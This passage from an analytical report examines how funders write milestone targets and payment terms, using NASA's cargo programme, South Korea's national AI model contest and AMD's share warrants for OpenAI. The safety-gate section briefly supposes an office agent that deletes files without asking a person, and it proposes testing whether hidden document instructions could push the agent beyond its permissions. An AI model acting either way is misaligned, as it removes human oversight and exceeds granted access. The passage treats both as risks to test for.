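These cases have no control group, so they can't show how much improvement the targets caused. L-CSC's operators might have looked for the same savings just to reduce their electricity bill. A place in a public ranking also puts less pressure on people than a tranche of funding that decides whether a small company survives. With more at stake, a developer has more reason to push into the range where improving the metric no longer serves the goal, or to look for an error large enough to guarantee success.

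A funder that gave up numerical targets would have to rely on reports and presentations, which developers can also tailor. A measured target is still a good choice when it closely tracks the funder's goal and the developer has plenty of honest ways to improve. A laboratory that already runs its chips at high utilisation has few honest ways left to cut its cost per FLOP, so a large payment for a further cut gives it a strong reason to try dishonest ones.

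## Writing the milestones and the payment terms

A contract's payment terms affect how hard a developer tries, how much an honest failure costs it, and how tempted it is to cheat. NASA, the South Korean government and the American chipmaker AMD have all tied large rewards to stated results, but on very different terms.

### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA started its commercial cargo programme in 2005 with a fixed contribution of $500 million, and paid companies a set amount for each milestone they completed. Its first partners were SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. NASA's agreement with Rocketplane Kistler shows that it included Kistler Aerospace, the firm whose earlier contract NASA had withdrawn. A 2009 GAO review found that the vast majority of the project's spending had gone on milestone payments.

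Rocketplane Kistler made too little progress, so NASA ended the agreement and brought in Orbital Sciences in 2008, according to Surf Wiki. Fixed payments limited NASA's losses because it owed nothing for milestones the company hadn't reached, and the company had to cover any cost overruns.

The payments did not keep the programme on time. *Commercial Launch Vehicles* (Chaplain, 2011), GAO's testimony to Congress in May 2011, describes how NASA was managing the delays. SpaceX flew its demonstration mission in 2012 and Orbital flew its own in 2013, both after the Space Shuttle's last flight in 2011. A hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2011) explains that NASA had felt free to experiment because it assumed its own Ares 1 rocket and Orion capsule could be available by about 2013, but neither was ready by then. A funder with no alternative can't easily punish a late developer by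 withdrawing, so it helped that NASA was paying two developers.

NASA then ordered 31 supply missions from the two companies for $5.9 billion, an average of $191.3 million each, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* (2018). The original $500 million was less than the price of three such missions. NASA later estimated that its traditional contracts would have cost four to ten times as much, according to Kowatek's blog article *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs*. Nobody can check what the traditional contracts would have cost, but NASA was satisfied enough to use the same type of agreement again, for example in its *Funded Space Act Agreement* (2021) with Blue Origin for a private space station.

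Other companies have done worse under fixed prices. According to Surf Wiki, some later refused to bid for NASA's fixed-price work and others lost a lot of money on it. Fixed prices save the funder money only as long as some company is willing to bear such losses.

### South Korea's national AI contest

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to build its own foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. The models were meant to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). That August the science ministry chose five teams and planned to drop one every six months, The Asia Business Daily reported in *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

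The teams that survive a round receive computing power. For the second half of 2026, each gets about 1,000 AI chips, which would cost some 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent for six months, according to a ministry briefing reported by 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

#### What counts as built from scratch

In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams instead of one. NC AI's overall score was too low, according to Venture Square. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, failed on originality. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the evaluation had not considered Naver's explanation and that teams had ten days to object. The ministry then opened a second-chance round to fill the extra vacancy, according to Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after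 first review*. The place went to Motif Technologies, a small developer that had failed to get into the contest the previous August.

Originality was a pass-or-fail requirement, and it is hard to define. A developer can borrow a published design, another team's training code, ready-trained parameters for one component, or text written by somebody else's model. "Built from scratch" might forbid all of these or only the ready-trained parameters. A workable clause would require the developer to train every parameter itself from random starting values and to declare any text from other models. It would allow published designs and code. An auditor could check most of this against early saved copies of the model.

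#### How Motif lost

The second round, in August 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users' ratings. Motif came top on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark index, but was eliminated. Han (2026) published Motif's scores in *Second Round of Dokpamo*. The ministry gave only the averages for all four teams, but the averages for the other three can be calculated from those and Motif's scores.

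| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.9 |

Motif scored 47 out of 100 on the international index, which earned it 11.75 of the 25 points the contest gave for the index. Motif would have matched the other three teams' average only if the contest had given about 56 points for benchmarks and 9 for users, so a small change in the weights would not have closed the gap.

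Developers were also accused of tuning their models to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no proof of systematic memorisation, so the ministry ignored the issue in its scoring. Artificial Analysis knows its own index best, but it has an interest in the index's reputation, so a second opinion would have been useful.

#### A target that others overtook

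The contest's larger problem is that the world's leading models kept improving. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry will still choose two finalists from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in February 2027. A separate programme to build a frontier model, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, is due to begin the following month.

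In October, four months before the final round, the ministry was still discussing the criteria with the three teams. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, also said he had not decided whether the two winners would receive support in the form originally planned (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The teams were therefore preparing without knowing exactly how to pass or what they would win.

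### AMD's share warrants for OpenAI

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, for 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in tranches by buying AMD's chips. Because the seller is rewarding its customer, the warrant is closer to a discount than to research funding, and the two companies agreed to treat it as a discount for tax. It is still one of the largest milestone payments in AI. MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake* gives AMD's share price just before the deal as $164.67, which values the 160 million shares at about $26 billion.

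AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American financial regulator, sets out conditions for OpenAI to earn AMD shares. The first tranche vests, meaning that OpenAI earns it, after AMD delivers chips that draw one gigawatt of power. For all the shares to vest, OpenAI or its partners must buy six gigawatts' worth of chips, and AMD's share price must pass a series of targets, ending at $600. OpenAI must also meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use a vested tranche. AMD blacked out those conditions and the detailed vesting schedule in the public copy.

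AMD and OpenAI differ on what must happen to the first gigawatt before the tranche vests. AMD's filing refers to delivery, while OpenAI's announcement refers to "deployment". For a similar warrant that AMD gave Meta in February 2026, the filing copied by Boardroom Alpha refers to shipment. A chip counts as shipped once it has left AMD's warehouse, but it may be months before anyone plugs it in. The blacked-out terms may define the condition for OpenAI. A public contract should publish the definition of whichever term it uses.

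Gigawatts are a convenient unit for a five-year deal because the target doesn't need revising each time newer chips do more computing with the same power. However, they measure only how much equipment OpenAI buys, so idle chips would still count towards the target.

*AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that the servers would start shipping by the end of September. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that AMD recorded a $1,097 million cost for the OpenAI and Meta warrants in its results for that quarter, as deliveries began. This is an accounting charge and doesn't show that OpenAI has earned any shares yet. AMD expects to say more about the timing in 2027.

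At AMD's share price of about $540 in November, OpenAI's 160 million shares would be worth $86 billion, more than three times their value when the companies signed. AMD can accept that increase because its other shareholders have gained too. A ministry should set its payments in money, because its fixed budget could not cover a similar rise.

It is also hard to tell how many of the sales the warrants caused. Colliander quotes an analyst, Bob O'Donnell, who thinks the warrants contributed but that customers' desire for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

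### Choosing the terms

An all-or-nothing payment is simple, and it suits a result that has little value until it is complete, such as a drone alarm, which is no use to a base if nobody trusts it. But it makes a tiny difference near the pass mark worth the whole payment. If a developer must cut energy use by 50 per cent to earn $50 million and has reached 49, the last percentage point is worth $50 million. Paying $1 million per point instead reduces that to $1 million, which is rarely enough to justify cheating. A graded payment does need a metric that both sides trust across the whole range, because a measurement error anywhere in that range changes the payment.

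Small, frequent tranches help developers that are short of cash, and they limit what the funder loses if a developer fails. But each tranche needs an audit, and a $300,000 audit is 0.6 per cent of a $50 million tranche and 3 per cent of a $10 million one. The final tranche should be large enough to keep the developer interested, since the hardest work often comes last.

When a programme has several metrics, the funder can add the scores together or pay for each metric separately. The Korean contest added them, so a team could make up for poor usability with good benchmark scores, or the reverse. Separate payments avoid arguments about weights. If one quality is essential, the funder should set a minimum for it in the contract rather than give it more points.

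Contracts should use gates sparingly. An honest developer with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of three independent gates has only a 73 per cent chance of passing them all, and will want a higher price for the risk. A gate should therefore cover only conditions that the funder would never relax in return for a better result elsewhere.

A sealed test, whose questions the developer doesn't see in advance, is the best defence against training for the test. When both sides sign, the tester should give them a practice set of similar questions and a digital fingerprint of the real ones, so that nobody can swap the real questions later unnoticed. Sealed tests can contain mistakes, as can public ones such as SWE-bench Verified, so the developer should be able to see the questions afterwards and challenge the marking. The tester should then retire those questions.

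#### Revising a target

A contract needs some room to change, or the buyer may end up paying for an obsolete result, but the developer can't plan if the terms change too easily. The safest revisions follow a formula that both sides accepted at the start. Under AMD's warrant, for example, the number of shares OpenAI can buy doubles automatically if AMD splits each share in two. A cost target that follows a published price index works in the same way.

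Some changes need judgement, and the contract should specify who may propose them and the last date for changes. NASA's agreement with Blue Origin opens with a table for numbered and dated amendments, which makes it easy to see later what changed and when. The Korean ministry sensibly consulted its teams, but did so in the middle of the contest. In September, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collected advice from several experts. One of them, Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University, wanted the ministry to state specific targets and milestones beforehand so that companies could prepare and would accept the result.

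#### Repayment and disputes

A developer that honestly earns one tranche and fails to earn the next should keep the first. Otherwise it can't safely spend the money, and the payment works like a loan. Under AMD's warrant, for example, if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it, OpenAI still receives the shares it has fully earned but loses the rest. The developer should have to repay a tranche if its evidence was false, and the contract should allow a few years to discover this.

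Most disputes in a milestone programme will be about measurements, and judges are poorly placed to decide whether a power meter covered the right machines. The two sides can name a technical expert in the contract and agree to accept that person's findings of fact, leaving only legal questions to a court. The warrant between AMD and OpenAI includes a narrow version of this, in which an appraiser chosen by both companies values AMD's shares if they ever have no market price. For other disputes, the warrant applies Delaware law and rules out a jury.

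### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a developer can earn $50 million for a milestone. It can't reach the pass mark honestly, but it could fake the result for $5 million. If the auditor catches it, the developer loses the payment and also pays a penalty F. With a probability q of detection, and all amounts in millions, its expected gain is:

50 × (1 − q) − F × q − 5

This is zero when q = 45 / (50 + F). If the chance of detection is higher than that, the developer would do better to accept that it has failed.

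A developer that might succeed honestly has more to lose by cheating. If the honest route costs $15 million and has a 50% chance of success, it is worth $10 million on average. Cheating must then be worth more than $10 million on average, rather than more than zero, to be the better choice, so the threshold falls to 35 / (50 + F).

| Penalty on top of losing the payment | Detection needed if the developer can't pass honestly | Detection needed if the honest route is worth $10 million |
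|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% |
| $50 million | 45% | 35% |
| $100 million | 30% | 23% |
| $400 million | 10% | 8% |

Refusing to pay for a fake result is a weak deterrent by itself, because it works only if audits catch nine cheats in ten, and few do. A penalty as large as the payment halves the detection rate the funder needs. A much larger penalty puts honest developers at risk, because auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 2 per cent of honest developers, a $400 million penalty costs an honest developer $8 million on average. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce a penalty out of proportion to the harm.

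The funder also has to be able to collect the penalty. A start-up that would go bankrupt under a $50 million penalty has little more to fear from a $400 million one. The funder can ask for a bank guarantee or hold back part of each earlier tranche until the programme ends.

Smaller tranches can also help. If the same $50 million is paid in five tranches and each fake costs $5 million, a developer who fakes the result for one $10 million tranche loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 50 per cent, even without a penalty. If one trick works for all five tranches, the developer pays for it only once, but the trick has to pass five audits. If the audits are independent and each has a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. The contract must let the funder recover any payments made before the trick was detected.

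The calculation assumes that the developer weighs the odds and cares only about money. Many people would not commit fraud whatever the odds, and a founder whose company is about to fail may do so even when the odds are very bad. Nobody knows the true value of q either. The formula is most useful for comparing terms, since it shows how much extra auditing would have the same effect as a change in the penalty or the payment.

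### The example programme's final schedule

The managers of the example programme can now replace their three one-line drafts. They offer up to $50 million for each milestone and test all three in month 24. The programme and every number in the schedule are invented.

| Term | Training | Energy | Drone detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Cost of training a model that gets 80% of a sealed test right | Energy per correctly completed office task | Drones that guards hear about in time; false alarms per week |
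| Boundary | All computing that went into the model, including synthetic data and discarded steps | AI chips, servers, reserve machines, cooling and power conversion, for every attempt | Detector, operators and communications at a working base |
| Baseline | Best published method, on the same chips in the same month | Most efficient open-weight system that gets 90% right, in the same week | Existing radar and guards, on the same flights |
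| Pass mark | 5% below baseline; full payment at 30% | 10% below baseline; full payment at 50%; at least 90% of 1,000 tasks correct | At most one miss in 93 flights and one false alarm in five weeks; no worse than baseline |
| Evidence | Job logs, invoices, saved models, partial rerun | Calibrated meters, request logs, sealed tasks | Witnessed flights, alarm records, software fingerprint; 29 red-team flights scored separately |
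| Auditor | Computing auditor paid by the funder | Measurement laboratory paid by the funder | Independent test team with security clearance |
| Payment | $2 million for each percentage point beyond 5 | $1.25 million for each percentage point beyond 10 | $50 million or nothing |
| Revision rule | If the test leaks, replace it and run the reference method on both versions | If the tasks leak, replace them and run the reference system on both versions | Both sides may update the list of drones until month 18 |

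The training milestone has changed most. Paying for a lower cost per FLOP would not reward the developer for a better training method, so the managers now pay for reductions in the cost of training a model to a fixed quality. For comparison, an independent team trains a model to the same quality with the best published method. Both use the same type of chip at the same assumed price, so the comparison depends only on chip-hours. Training a second model is expensive, so the managers have picked a quality level that costs about $2 million to reach.

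Under this baseline, if the developer published its discoveries before month 24, the independent team could use them and the developer's advantage would disappear. The contract therefore excludes the developer's publications from the reference method.

The developer receives each of the three payments only if the auditors have had access to the records from the first day and the system passes a safety evaluation. If the developer submits false evidence, it must repay the money for that milestone and owes a further $50 million, which a bank guarantees. A small firm would also need an advance, which the managers could deduct from later payments.

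#### An honest developer and a gaming one

Two imaginary developers show how much the wording matters. Assume that each of the original drafts would also have paid $50 million.

The honest developer invents a training method that needs 20 per cent fewer chip-hours than the reference. Its office system uses 36 per cent less energy per correct task than its rival and gets 93 per cent of tasks right. Its detector misses one drone in 93 flights, raises no false alarms and does better than the base's radar. But newer chips have cut its cost per FLOP by only 45 per cent, and its energy per inference has fallen sixfold rather than tenfold.

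A developer could game the training cost milestone by pricing its first training run at $3 per chip-hour and its last at $1.50. To meet the inference energy milestone, it could replace its office system with a tiny model that gives short answers, 12 per cent of them correct. To meet the defence milestone, it could demonstrate its detector on one clear afternoon at a quiet airfield.

| Milestone | Honest: original drafts | Honest: final schedule | Gaming: original drafts | Gaming: final schedule |
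|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $0 | $30 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Energy | $0 | $32.5 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Drone detection | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Total | $50 million | $112.5 million | $150 million | $0 |

Under the final schedule, changing the assumed price has no effect, the tiny model falls far below the 90 per cent minimum, and the detector misses nine drones in 93 flights. The developer trying to game the milestones could still cheat, for instance by running part of its training on a sister company's chips and hiding the bill. But it would have to falsify evidence to do so, whereas the original drafts allowed it to collect $150 million without lying.

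The honest developer was a little lucky to pass, because a detector with a true detection rate of 99 per cent fails the 93-flight test about a quarter of the time. The managers could allow one retake, but each attempt would then need 110 flights, with at most one miss, to keep an inadequate detector's overall chance of passing at 5 per cent.

### Should a safety evaluation be a gate?

All three results could improve while the systems became more dangerous. A cheaper training method also makes it cheaper to build a harmful model. An office agent might save energy by no longer asking a person before it deletes files. A more sensitive drone detector could put friendly pilots at risk if the base connected it to a gun.

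A gate stops the developer from trading safety for something else. If safety were one part of a total score, a large enough energy saving could make up for a serious fault. A developer whose system is sound also loses nothing under a gate.

There are two good objections to a safety gate. First, nobody can yet write a test for "safe", so a gate can check only for particular faults, and a pass may make people think a system is safer than it is. Second, tying payment to the test result may make the result less reliable. A gate in front of all three payments puts $150 million at stake, which would make the most important test in the programme also the most tempting one to cheat on. If faking a pass costs $5 million, cheating is unprofitable only when the chance of detection exceeds 97 per cent, or 73 per cent with a $50 million penalty.

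The funder can avoid most of this by suspending payment after a failure instead of cancelling it. Suppose the repair costs the developer $10 million and the six-month delay another $7.5 million. If the repaired system will pass, admitting the failure is worth $132.5 million to the developer. Faking the result is worth $145 million if it goes undetected, but the developer risks losing everything, so faking is the worse choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 8 per cent, even with no added penalty. However, the developer must believe that the repair will work. If the fault is built into the design, the developer will again be tempted to fake the result.

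On balance, the example programme should have the gate, with a narrow list of tests. Before anyone releases the trained model, independent testers would check whether it gives useful help with weapons or cyberattacks. They would also test whether hidden instructions in a document could make the office agent exceed its permissions, and whether an intruder could silence the drone detector. The developer would have to report serious incidents, with no deduction for doing so. Research into broader safety questions needs separate money, because no pass mark would measure it.

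### Safe bets and other ways to pay

A common objection to milestones is that they push developers towards modest, predictable work, and the arithmetic supports it. Suppose a funder pays $50 million for any cost reduction of at least 30 per cent, and a developer can choose between two research plans.

| Plan | Chance of success | Value to the funder if it works | Expected value to the funder | Expected payment to the developer |
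|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the current method | 80% | $60 million | $48 million | $40 million |
| Try a new method that could cut costs tenfold | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | $5 million |

The funder would prefer the new method, but the developer will improve the current one. To make the new method equally attractive to the developer, the funder would have to promise $400 million for a tenfold cut. The final schedule has the same weakness because it pays nothing extra for training savings beyond 30 per cent.

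Milestones can narrow research in a second way, by prescribing the method as well as the result. A contract that requires a certain number of parameters by month 12 rules out a developer that finds a way to use fewer. Paying for results leaves the method open, but it doesn't help a researcher who doesn't yet know what result to aim for.

Plain grants suit that early stage better. The funder bears the loss if the work fails, but a researcher can follow a surprising result without asking anyone to amend a contract. Prizes can attract teams the funder has never heard of, but those teams have to finance themselves, and many will duplicate one another's work.

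Expert judgement can be part of any of these schemes. Experts notice things that nobody thought to write into a contract, such as an elegant method with a disappointing first result, and developers can't easily train a model to please a panel whose questions they don't know. But experts' decisions are harder to predict and to challenge, and their scores may barely distinguish the candidates. In the second Korean round, the experts' first and fourth choices were only 2.4 points apart out of 35. Seung-hyun Lee, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argued that evaluators should measure usability with reproducible figures such as response time and running cost. He also wanted the international index to be a pass-or-fail test or to carry only 20 to 30 per cent of the weight, so that public money wouldn't go into optimising models for a foreign leaderboard.

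A funder can change its funding method as a project matures. It might begin with small grants to several teams, let experts choose which to continue, and introduce milestones once a team has built something worth measuring. The example programme's drone detector is ready for a milestone because people already know what a good detector does, but a new kind of training method probably isn't ready until it has worked at least once.

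South Korea is now trying another approach for its frontier model. The government plans to invest in a chosen developer and expects private investors to put in a similar amount. Ryu said companies and experts had agreed on the need to concentrate resources instead of spreading them among competing teams. He thinks it unrealistic to match the richest American companies but hopes to come close to the best Chinese models. His ministry was still asking experts what result would convince the public that the money had been well spent.
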